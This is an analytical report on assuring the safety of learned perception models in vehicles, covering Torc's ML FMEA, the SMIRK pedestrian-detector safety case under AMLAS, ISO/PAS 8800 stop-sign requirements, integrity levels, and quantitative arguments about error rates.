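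On the road, the detector misses the person beside the car, and the truck doesn't slow down or move over unless another sensor detects them. The logs may look normal, because a missed detection leaves no unusual prediction to investigate. The team would have to look for disagreements between camera and lidar, or for moments when a safety driver took over.

One of the presenters at Torc's webinar argued that more training data could be the wrong remedy if the cause is a systematic labelling error. An analyst studying the intended functionality might recommend more data at this point, but more pictures labelled under the same instructions would repeat the error. Tracing the failure back through the pipeline gives the team a reason to rewrite the instructions and relabel the pictures it already has.

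### Hazards in the content of the data

A well-run pipeline can still produce a data set that lacks examples of dangerous situations. In *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Journal of System Safety, 2023), H. Glenn Carter and colleagues propose a separate hazard analysis of the data for aircraft software. They suggest a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in which analysts consider how the model would be affected if an attribute or source of the data were wrong or missing. Analysts would do this before data collection, so that the hazards determine what to collect.

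Carter and colleagues take their example from CV-HAZOP, a list of 1,469 ways in which the input to a computer-vision system can cause trouble. Each entry combines a location in the system with a guide word and gives the consequence and the risk. They would add the expected effect on the learned model and, where data exist, a probability. A team can then compare its data set with the list. It can fill a gap with synthetic data or add a requirement elsewhere in the system. It should report any remaining gap to the certification authority.

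For the truck, such an analysis would call for pictures of partly hidden people at night. It would not reveal that the annotators had skipped them, so a team needs both analyses. It is also hard to show that a list of hazards is complete, since even one with 1,469 entries covers only what its compilers thought of.

### Evidence for Torc's method

The 2025 paper includes no trial of the method, and Schmitt and colleagues write that a proof of concept is still needed to demonstrate the benefits. By the time of the webinar, Torc had spent several months applying the method to one of its models, and the presenters invited other organisations to join a group to compare results. They did not report how many failures the method had found or whether the model had improved. Seifert's part in the paper is not an outside assessment, because he had worked at Torc until about a year before the webinar.

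The paper also cites ISO TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety that lists process-level FMEA among its methods. This supports the choice of FMEA but is not evidence that it prevents failures in learned models. The closest thing to such evidence is Google's interviews, which used a different checklist and were run by the people who wrote that checklist.

Researchers could easily test whether the template helps teams find faults. They could plant known faults in a pipeline, such as a batch of missing labels, give one team the template, let another work as usual, and compare how many faults each team finds. Showing that the template prevents dangerous errors on the road would take far longer, because such errors are rare.

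### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires risk and quality management for systems it classes as high-risk. These duties fall mainly on the provider, usually the company that develops the system.

- **Article 9, risk management.** Throughout the system's life, the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable, and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen beforehand.
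- **Article 15, accuracy.** The system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use.
- **Article 17, quality management.** The provider must have written procedures for design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Data management includes labelling.

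These articles set no numerical limit on errors. The provider chooses the metric and the threshold, and a poor choice could hide a dangerous failure, as the AUC did for the hip-fracture detector at Stanford.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The amendment also lets smaller companies scale down their quality management if they keep the rigour needed to comply.

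Once the European Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. In July 2026 the European standards bodies published EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as the first standard in support of the EU AI Act. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act. The standard took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

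Companies thus had a standard for managing quality before they had one for risk management or accuracy. How these standards are developed is in dispute. In November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

When asked at the webinar whether the ML FMEA could help a company meet the Act's risk management duty, one presenter gave a clear yes. That is plausible for a fracture detector sold as a medical device. But the Act lists road vehicles in Section B of its Annex I, and under the amended Article 2 only a few provisions apply to AI in those products. Articles 9, 15 and 17 are not among them, so their duties can apply to Torc's self-driving trucks only indirectly, through the EU's vehicle rules.

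### How much a sound process is worth

Torc's presenters accepted that the FMEA cannot determine how rigorous a team's controls must be, and that a hazard analysis of the vehicle has to do this. One presenter gave the hypothetical example of a safety goal that permits ten failures per billion hours, from which a team would calculate how many wrong labels it could accept. The team would also need to know how the share of wrong labels affects the rate at which the truck fails to detect people, and the FMEA does not provide this.

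A label check can at least put an upper limit on the share of pedestrians that annotators missed. In the earlier safety case, 30,000 encounters without a miss supported a claim of fewer than one miss in 10,000, provided that the labels were correct. Suppose a second team uses lidar to pick out 1,000 pedestrians at random and finds that the annotators had labelled all of them. By the same 3/n rule, the share of unlabelled pedestrians is below 0.3%, or 30 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If the model misses the same people as the annotators, its true miss rate could be about thirty times the claimed limit while the test still shows no misses. To lower the limit on missing labels to 1 in 10,000, the second team would have to check about 30,000 pedestrians, as many as in the test.

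Other controls, such as a code review or a documented cleaning procedure, give no number at all. They can still make an assessor more confident, and Bayes' rule shows what that confidence is worth. Suppose, for simplicity, that a detector misses either 1 pedestrian in 100,000 (a good detector) or 1 in 1,000 (a bad one). After n encounters without a miss,

odds that it is bad = initial odds × (0.999 / 0.99999)ⁿ.

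An assessor impressed by the process might start with a 10% probability that the detector is bad. After 1,000 clean encounters, that falls to about 4%. An assessor who gives the process no credit might start at 50%, and the same test lowers that only to 27%. The second assessor would need about 2,200 more clean encounters to reach 4%. A sound process can therefore replace much testing, but a completed FMEA does not show that 10% is the right starting probability.

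A good development process is stronger evidence of a good product for conventional aviation software than for a learned model, because reviewers can check the software's code against its requirements. For a learned model, they have to rely much more on tests, which depend on the same data and labels as the development process.

Evidence of a bad process carries more weight than evidence of a good one. If an auditor finds that test pictures leaked into the training set, the 30,000 clean encounters no longer support the claim, however good the other controls are. Evidence of a good process could carry more weight than it does now if companies kept records of how their systems later performed. Google had scores for 36 teams' systems, and comparing those scores with later failures would have shown whether higher-scoring systems failed less often. With such records, an assessor could defend starting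 at 10%.

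## SMIRK: a complete safety case for a pedestrian detector

Assessors can give credit for a sound development process only if they can inspect its records. A Swedish research project published the requirements, data, code, test results and safety argument for SMIRK, a small system that brakes automatically for pedestrians and runs only in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) argue that the system's learned component is safe within a narrow set of conditions. They believed theirs was the first complete and fully public safety case for such a component in a driver-assistance system. The published counts are detailed enough to check the argument, and some contradict it.

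### The six stages of AMLAS

The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes six stages that run alongside model development. The stages involve 34 artefacts, which are documents, data sets, argument templates and test results. Each stage ends with a section of the safety case, for which York supplies a template in Goal Structuring Notation. The template's claims are already written, and the team fills in the details and attaches the artefacts as evidence.

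| Stage | Main output | In SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that fall to the learned component | Recognise pedestrians on a collision course, and nothing else. |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model | Six performance limits and four robustness requirements |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and three separate data sets | Simulated scenes with eight human figures and five solid shapes |
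| 4. Learning | A trained model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | A YOLOv5 object detector, tested on 139,526 images |
| 5. Verification | Tests on data that played no part in development | 208,884 images, tested by engineers from another company |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the model inside the whole system | 38 driving scenarios, each run again with random changes |

AMLAS covers only the learned component. The safety requirements, including the acceptable risk, have to come from a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, and the correctness of that analysis is a stated assumption of the safety case.

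### From a workshop to two requirements

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead of the car. If the car would hit one of them within four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to the detector. When the detector finds a pedestrian, a second model checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a few simple rules discard impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes with full force.

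The team kept the operational design domain very small so that it could finish the safety case. SMIRK is meant for single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

At a hazard workshop, people from all the partner organisations identified two hazards. The first was a missed pedestrian, which they rated very high for severity but also high for controllability, because the driver can still brake. The second was "ghost braking", or braking hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which they rated high for severity and very low for controllability, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. The controllability rating for a missed pedestrian is generous. An attentive driver can brake, but an automatic emergency brake matters most when the driver has not reacted.

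Each hazard led to one requirement for the learned component:

- It must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar predicts a collision within four seconds.
- It must reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data.

Both hazards can arise without a malfunction, so they fall under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262. The second requirement only partly addresses its hazard, because an object that resembles the training data, such as a life-size picture of a person, could still trigger the brakes.

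### What the 93% limit represents

The team set numerical targets for these requirements. The component had to identify pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy, and its false negative rate within 50 m could be at most 7%. It could produce at most one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 m. It could miss a pedestrian at most once in 99% of five-image sequences (half a second of video). It also had to place each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position and process at least ten images a second.

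The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, in which a component must detect any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". Hawkins and colleagues say their examples are only meant to clarify the text, and they advise that a system's safety requirements should include explicit criteria for acceptable risk. Borg and colleagues checked that 93% was feasible for SMIRK, first in a preliminary analysis and later in system tests, but this does not show that a detector which only just reaches 93% is safe.

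Two detectors with 93% accuracy per image can pose very different risks. If one misses pedestrians in 7% of images at random, the probability that it misses the same pedestrian in five successive images is 0.07⁵, or about 1 in 600,000. If the other recognises 93 people out of 100 in every image and never recognises the other seven, the car fails to brake for about one person in 14. The limit on repeated misses does not distinguish the detectors either, because both would fail it. The first would miss a pedestrian at least twice in about 4% of five-image sequences, and the second in 7%.

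In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025), Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, who developed AMLAS, have since sketched how a limit could be derived from risk. For a car that must detect stop signs, they first ask how many signs it could acceptably miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They then account for how many signs the car will meet and how many images of each sign its camera will supply. The resulting requirement is that the detector must find the sign in 95% of images taken within 80 m. However, they do not show the calculation, and they list the choice of precise metrics among the open questions.

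### Simulated people and shapes

AMLAS calls for data requirements on relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. SMIRK's completeness requirements included images of pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 m. For accuracy, the box marking a pedestrian in the training data could be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.

Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the requirements. They read the documents separately, met to compare findings, and later checked the corrections. The inspection led to two more requirements, that the detector must recognise pedestrians regardless of size and that it must recognise them regardless of appearance.

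The simulator's catalogue had eight suitable human figures, and the team ran each through 616 scenarios with varying speed, angle and distance. The team also sent five solid shapes across the road to represent objects that should not trigger the brakes. The simulator records which pixels belong to the pedestrian, so the labels did not depend on human annotators. This removes the danger in the truck example, where annotators left out people standing beside cars.

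The images were so alike that the team put different figures in each data set.

| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

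This is a harder and more informative test than a random split because every figure in the verification set is new to the model. But it also means the verification set contains only three people.

### Results on 208,884 images

Engineers from Infotiv, a project partner, led the verification. They had not helped develop the model, which another partner, Semcon, built with support from the research institute RISE. The table gives the results for the detector alone and with the out-of-distribution check.

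| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector's largest position error was 12.8 cm, well within the limit. In later tests of the whole system, the slowest image took 52 milliseconds to process, about half the permitted time.

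The first row understates how well the detector performed, because the team divided the number of correct detections by the number of all images, including those with no pedestrian in view. A perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%, so the detector's 96.1% was almost the maximum. If a tenth of the images had contained no pedestrian, a perfect detector would have scored 90% and failed.

The detector draws a box around each pedestrian it finds. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between this box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Anything less is a false positive, even when there is a person in the box. Some of the false positives were therefore distant children in badly fitting boxes, for whom braking would have been right. Borg and colleagues found that newcomers to the project struggled with this definition, and they recommend training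 the whole team in it.

The mix of images also makes the false-positive rate look small. The three human figures account for 207,884 of the 208,884 images. The other 1,000 show cubes and pyramids, 708 of them within 80 m. On its own, the detector produced 330 false positives at that range. The results by distance attribute only 24 of those to images from the pedestrian scenarios, so the other 306 must come from the shapes. That is about 43 false positives per 100 images of shapes. The overall rate is only 0.21% because it divides the 330 false positives by all 158,066 images within 80 m.

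For ghost braking, 43% is the more relevant figure. SMIRK uses the camera only when the radar has detected an object in the car's path, and the hazard arises when that object is not a pedestrian. Adding more images of pedestrians to the test would have brought the official rate below 0.1% without making the car less likely to brake for a pyramid.

### A check that also rejects people

The out-of-distribution check was meant to solve this problem. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. The team trained the autoencoder on the development data, so it should reconstruct familiar things well and unfamiliar things badly. SMIRK rejects the detection if the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels exceeds 0.004.

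The team tried giving the autoencoder the whole camera image, but the background obscured the differences between people and shapes. The autoencoder worked better on the contents of the detector's bounding box, stretched to a standard shape. At very short range it still could not distinguish cylinders from people, so SMIRK does not use the check within 10 m.

On the verification data, the check rejected every cube and pyramid. It also rejected many people, which raised the number of misses within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. Over all distances, misses rose from 54 to 2,600 for male figures but only from 74 to 87 for female figures.

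These labels are misleading because each group contained a single figure. The "male" group was the construction worker, the "female" group was the woman in business clothes, and the boy had his own group. The results are therefore weak evidence about men and women in general. The construction worker's clothing is a likelier cause than sex, since the figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes, but one figure is not enough to confirm this. If clothing is the cause, it is a serious weakness, because road workers often stand in roads.

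The published counts also imply a miss rate of about 8.5% for the construction worker, which is above the limit of 7%. Of the 2,927 misses within 50 m, 249 were of the boy and at most 87 were of the woman, which leaves at least 2,591 misses of the construction worker in roughly 30,650 images. Borg and colleagues identified children as the most troublesome group and showed that the component met the limits for them, but they published no such calculation for the construction worker. The overall rate of 3.2% hid his result, much as the averages hid weak subgroups in the hip-fracture study. His miss rate is hard to reconcile with the requirement to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

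The rate per image could understate the effect in use, because once the check has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly whatever later images show. SMIRK then does not brake for it, and the safety case relies on the driver to take over.

The value of the check depends on what share of the objects in the car's path are pedestrians, and on how harmful a missed pedestrian is compared with ghost braking. Within 80 m, the check raised the miss rate from 0.14% to 2.0% of images containing a pedestrian and cut the false alarm rate on shapes from 43% to zero. If the two errors were equally harmful and these rates held on the road, the check would reduce total harm unless pedestrians made up more than about 96% of the objects. If a missed pedestrian were ten times as harmful as ghost braking, that threshold would fall to about 70%. The team published no estimate of the share of pedestrians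 or the relative harm.

A different threshold would not remove the conflict. A higher one would accept more unfamiliar people but also more unfamiliar objects, because the reconstruction error measures only how unfamiliar something is. Training on more kinds of clothing would help with those kinds. Designers could also reduce the harm from wrong rejections by changing how the system responds to a rejection, for example by warning the driver or braking gently.

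### One requirement with two limits

The last row of the results table does not match the written requirement, which allows repeated misses in 1% of five-image sequences. The test results use a limit of 3%. With the check switched on, the observed rate was 2.3%, so the component meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. Borg and colleagues report in the peer-reviewed paper that the component met the requirement, and they do not explain the difference.

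The 3% could be a slip or a late change that never reached the requirements. Either way, neither version met every written requirement on the verification data. The detector alone exceeded the limit on false positives, and the detector with the check exceeded the limit on repeated misses.

The discrepancy also exposes a gap in the argument, because nothing in the safety case links either 1% or 3% to a number of injuries. Readers therefore cannot tell which figure is right. If the team had derived the limit from an acceptable risk, readers could repeat the derivation to check. The formal inspections, independent verification and 34 artefacts did not prevent the problem, but the project's openness allowed outsiders to find it.

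### Braking tests

A detector's errors matter only if they affect what the car does, so the last stage of AMLAS tests the whole system. The team listed six features of an encounter, including the pedestrian's appearance and speed and the car's speed, and their possible values gave 2,430 combinations. A program chose 25 of these scenarios that together covered the possible pairs of values, and it chose another 13 for the solid shapes in the same way. The team then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values.

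SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a shape. Two of the 25 still ended in a collision:

- A pedestrian who started 15 m ahead was hit at 3.11 m/s, after the car had slowed from 11 m/s.
- A pedestrian who started 20 m ahead ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s. It hit her at 15.99 m/s.

The second result is puzzling because the short distance does not fully explain why the car barely slowed. The car and the pedestrian were approaching each other at about 19 m/s, which left roughly a second before impact. A car braking hard on dry asphalt would normally lose several metres per second in that time. Borg and colleagues note the small loss of speed but give no further reason for it.

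Both scenarios counted as passes because the test required only that SMIRK start to brake. This matches the top-level requirement to begin emergency braking when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. No braking system can prevent every collision, and slowing from 11 to 3.11 m/s removes about 92% of the car's kinetic energy. But a safety case for a real car would have to establish how many such collisions are tolerable and at what speeds.

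The scenarios were also too few to reveal the problem with the construction worker. He appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, or eight runs counting repeats. If SMIRK failed to brake for him in 8.5% of encounters, it would still pass all eight runs about half the time (0.915⁸ ≈ 0.49).

### What a simulator can show

Simulation gave the team exact labels, control over every scene, and data that anyone can regenerate. It also let them simulate cars driving toward pedestrians without putting anyone at risk, which is especially useful for dangerous situations that seldom occur on the road.

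According to Borg and colleagues, the main weakness is in the examples of things that are not pedestrians. The simulated scenes contain only what somebody has scripted, and the background hardly changes apart from moving clouds. A camera on a real country road would capture trees, signs, shadows, animals and much else. Showing that the detector no longer brakes for cubes and pyramids provides little evidence about how it would respond to other objects. The team found no general method for specifying non-pedestrian examples when using synthetic data.

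The radar was simplified as well. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and every shape had the signature of a simple sphere. More realistic signatures might have changed the results of the braking tests. Some of the same researchers had earlier run very similar scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results.

The number of images also overstates the amount of evidence. The 208,884 images come from 1,848 walks by three figures and 40 crossings by two shapes, with over a hundred images for each walk. They are a large and varied sample of pedestrian positions in the frame, but only three figures test whether SMIRK recognises people who look different from those in its training data, and the component exceeded the miss limit for one of them.

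These weaknesses matter less for the claim the team made. SMIRK's operating environment is the simulator, so the tests and the intended use match almost perfectly. The code's documentation, RISE's *SMIRK*, forbids use in a real vehicle and states that the team assumed compliance with ISO 26262 instead of demonstrating it. Borg and colleagues expect that the requirements would carry over to a real car and that the data and deployment stages would change the most.

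Even the limited claim took a two-year project and a long safety case, and some of the difficulties were not technical. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project removed most of the record of who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens the study. An assessor would want that record to check whether the verification was independent.

### AMLAS since 2021

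Paterson and colleagues' 2025 version of AMLAS has 36 artefacts and a more demanding final stage. Developers must now record their assumptions about the computer, the sensors and the inputs the model will receive. They must check the computer and software against that record before release, and plan how to respond if an assumption fails during use. For example, compressing a model to fit a smaller computer may reduce its accuracy, so engineers have to repeat the verification on that computer.

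Teams have applied AMLAS to software that recommends treatment for sepsis, a satellite system that detects wildfires, and a tool that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Guidance for British defence and for the English health service also draws on it. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy, the York group that maintains AMLAS, lists SMIRK as one of three published examples in *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Paterson and colleagues see such studies as some evidence that AMLAS can be used in different fields, but they were still evaluating how effective it is. Their work concerns conventional models such as image classifiers, not large language models.

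The prostate cancer tool shows why the final stage now extends into use. After its release to clinics, its developers discovered a hazard their original analysis had missed. The tool could correctly report cancer in a sample but mark too little of the affected tissue on the accompanying map. That result would have counted as correct in an accuracy score. The developers went back to the first stage and revised the hazard analysis.

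## ISO/PAS 8800: setting error-rate targets for an object detector

SMIRK's developers took their 93% limit from an illustrative example rather than deriving it from an acceptable level of risk. In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. It describes how to derive a requirement on a learned model from a hazard, but leaves each manufacturer to set the error rates.

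A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is a document ISO can issue sooner than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts two existing car standards to AI components. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies. According to the introduction to the specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. Developers must instead write an assurance argument for each project, structured like the argument in a safety case. The vehicle's engineers still do the hazard analysis under the older standards.

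### From missed stop signs to a test score

A month later the British Standards Institution (BSI) published *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example by an academic who had helped to develop AMLAS. It uses the same stop-sign detector as Paterson and colleagues and gives much more detail.

The derivation starts, as in their sketch, from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. The system architect specifies in how many pictures, or frames, the detector must find a sign before the car responds. The car's top speed and its braking on a bad road determine how early those detections must come. Hawkins then states three requirements:

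- The detector must find a stop sign, in its correct location, in 95% of frames taken within 80 m.
- Where there is no sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

Hawkins does not show the calculation behind the 95% either, but an example with invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose the car meets 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles, the engineers tolerate one missed sign per 100,000 miles (1 in 20,000 signs), and the car stops in time if the detector finds the sign in at least five of the first ten frames. If errors in different frames are independent, a detector that is right in 95% of frames will fail to do this for about three signs in a million, well within the limit. But if the errors always fell on the same 5% of signs, the car would miss ten signs per 1,000 miles, a thousand times the limit.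 SMIRK's 93% also left this possibility open. The safety engineers would therefore also need a limit on misses per sign.

The second requirement is badly worded. Read literally, it allows false detections in up to 99% of the frames without a sign. Hawkins probably meant that the detector should be right in more than 99% of those frames. At ten frames a second, that still allows a false detection every ten seconds on average, so the rest of the system would have to filter out most of these errors, for example by checking the car's position on a map.

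The detector's developers then replace all three requirements with a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. As with the hip-fracture model, lowering the detector's threshold raises recall, the share of real signs found, but usually reduces precision, the share of reported signs that are real. Average precision is the average of precision over recall from 0 to 1, and mean average precision is usually the mean of that figure over several types of object. The score also reflects how well the detector locates signs, because it uses the same kind of box-overlap test as SMIRK's.

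Hawkins says that developers must justify an average precision of 0.90 by showing that it satisfies the three original requirements. That score alone does not guarantee the first, because a detector that finds 90% of signs with no false detections, and cannot find the rest at any threshold, scores 0.90 but fails the 95% requirement. For position, developers need to show that every box more than 1.2 m out of place has too little overlap to count as correct. Hawkins asks them to show the converse, that a box with too little overlap is more than 1.2 m out of place.

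### Data, design and verification

The detector must reach 0.90 throughout a range of conditions. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, sign damage and sign obstruction. These make 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every one that is viable. The example's data set has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, roughly 1,200 per type, so many combinations could have no image of a given sign. Hawkins notes that there are too few images of heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones.

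The data must also resemble the roads where the car will drive. The pictures come from German roads but the car is for Britain, so the team removes signs that British roads do not use. Another requirement is that the data set contain equal numbers of every British sign. Some wildlife warnings are too rare for this, so the team merges them into one class. This balances the data set but does not meet the requirement as written, because the detector no longer learns to tell those signs apart.

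The developers start from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, which shortens training. They train many candidate models and discard those that miss the targets. From the rest, they choose the model with the best compromise between missed signs and false detections, which requires judging how harmful each type of error is. Other parts of the system can reduce the demands on the model. For example, software can reject an image that is too dark or noisy and put the car into a safe state.

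People who did not develop the model then assemble the verification data, including difficult combinations such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Hawkins wants the detector to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver. In the test, its mean average precision stayed at or above 0.90 until artificial haze reached 0.5 on the test's scale. Hawkins does not convert that haze level into metres of visibility or report how well people do in the same haze, so the test does not show whether the detector matches a human driver. If the detector does not work well enough in dense fog, the vehicle's engineers can restrict the car to lighter fog.

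The assurance argument links all these steps, from the vehicle's requirements to the test results. Its main numbers come from different people.

| Number | Who chooses it | Basis in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed signs allowed per 1,000 miles | Vehicle safety engineers | An analysis under ISO 26262, with no value given |
| 95% of frames within 80 m | Safety engineers and the system architect | Signs per mile, frames per sign and braking distance, with no calculation shown |
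| Mean average precision of 0.90 | The detector's developers | A judged trade-off between the three requirements |
| Haze of 0.5 | Nobody, since it is a test result | The point up to which the model still scored 0.90 |

### Safety integrity levels

The first number in the table is the hardest to justify, and ISO 26262 does not readily supply it. The standard's automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from A to D, determine how rigorous development must be. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) reproduces the grading table, which amounts to adding three ratings. Engineers rate severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means hardest to control. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D.

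IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, assigns a failure probability to each of its four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) explains that engineers apply those probabilities only to random hardware faults. The standards treat every software fault as systematic and prescribe development measures for each level, without stating how effective the measures must be. Nobody can therefore show that a new measure for learned models, such as balancing the training data, is as effective as a conventional one at the same level.

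Hardware faults and learned errors also behave differently. Memory chips wear out at unpredictable times, so a second chip can usually take over when one fails. A second copy of the same detector adds no protection because it misses the same stop signs. A detector that misses a faded sign today will probably miss it again tomorrow, in every car with the same software. ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a level D function between two level B components only if the components are sufficiently independent, which is difficult to show for two models trained on the same pictures.

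The required rates are also very low. At SIL 4, the strictest level, a safety function may fail on 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes estimate that models for common classification tasks are wrong on 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 inputs. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because a car gets many pictures of each sign, but extra pictures help only to the extent that the model's errors differ between pictures.

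*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) takes a more favourable view of integrity levels. Because a level depends on the consequences of failure, assessors can treat an AI system as a black box and assign the level by the usual methods. This is a reasonable way to decide how dependable the stop-sign function must be, but it doesn't show how to demonstrate that a learned model is that dependable. Adler and Klaes recommend demonstrating this through an assurance case with an explicit argument for why the chosen measures are enough. ISO/PAS 8800 takes the same approach.

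### Burton's causal model

An explicit argument must include a reason why a score such as 0.90 should imply few missed signs. To provide one, Burton traces failures back to their causes. Suppose the training data contain few faded signs (the cause), so the model recognises them poorly (the insufficiency). A faded sign at dusk (the triggering condition) then leads to a missed detection (the error). The error becomes a failure if later processing, such as a comparison with a map, does not compensate for it. Burton urged the committees then drafting ISO/PAS 8800 and a related report to adopt a causal model of this kind, and the published specification includes one.

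Each metric measures a different link in this chain, so a good result for one link can't replace a result for another. The first two columns of the table follow Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector. The third, added here, lists what each metric does not establish.

| Metric | Evidence about | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on a representative test set | Failures overall | Rare conditions that the test set lacks |
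| Coverage of the operational design domain | Gaps in the data | Whether the model copes with the conditions covered |
| Robustness to small changes in the picture | Sensitivity to noise or tampering | How often such changes occur in use |
| Diagnostic coverage, the share of errors that runtime checks catch | Protection after an error | Kinds of error that nobody anticipated |

Hawkins's haze test belongs in the third row. It shows how much haze the detector can tolerate, but the rate of missed signs also depends on how often the car drives in worse haze.

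Diagnostic coverage can change the target for the model. In a hypothetical example, if the car may miss one sign in 10,000 and a map catches 90% of the detector's misses, the detector may miss one in 1,000. Burton would set the coverage separately for each type of error, since a false detection may be easier to catch than a missed one.

A count of missed pedestrians would not reveal which parts of the body a detector relies on. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect pedestrians and examined its internal activity on 383 street pictures from Munich. They selected ten internal features that responded to the lower half of the body more than 80% of the time. When they masked that half, the response rate fell to between 5% and 25%. A test set of partly hidden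 people might reveal this dependence, but only if it varied which part of the body was hidden. Because the researchers measured internal activity rather than missed pedestrians, they identified a possible weakness but did not establish a failure rate.

Burton's model helps developers choose evidence, but it has no formula for combining the metrics into a failure rate. He calls the remaining inference a "leap of faith" and wants developers to make it as small as possible.

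### The chance of leaving the tested scope

One part of that inference does have a simple formula. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, separate the failure rate inside the tested scope from the chance of being outside it. For a stop-sign detector, let p_in be the probability of missing a sign inside the scope, and p_out the probability that an encounter with a sign falls outside it. Then

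P(miss) ≤ p_in × (1 − p_out) + p_out.

The first term covers encounters inside the scope. Developers can't test a representative sample of everything outside it, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector always fails there, which makes the second term equal to p_out.

Suppose a detector has no misses in 30,000 independent encounters. By the zero-failure rule, p_in is below 0.01% with 95% confidence. Suppose also that one encounter in 500 falls outside the scope, perhaps because the sign has an unfamiliar design or snow on it. The table gives the limits that follow from these invented figures.

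| Case | p_in | p_out | Upper limit on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.210% |
| Tested miss rate ten times lower | 0.001% | 0.2% | 0.201% |
| Half as many encounters outside the scope | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.110% |

About 95% of the initial limit comes from encounters outside the scope. Demonstrating a tenfold lower miss rate would take about 300,000 encounters without a miss and would barely lower the limit. Halving p_out, for instance by keeping the car off certain roads, would almost halve it.

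Assuming that the detector always fails outside its scope is pessimistic. If it missed only 10% of signs there, the total would be about 0.03%, and two-thirds of that would still come from outside the scope. But developers have no representative test to support the 10% figure. The value of p_out is also uncertain, and in the invented example it affects the total more than the detector's tested error rate does. Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating p_out cautiously from fleet data and expert judgment, and they expect it to grow as signs and streets change.

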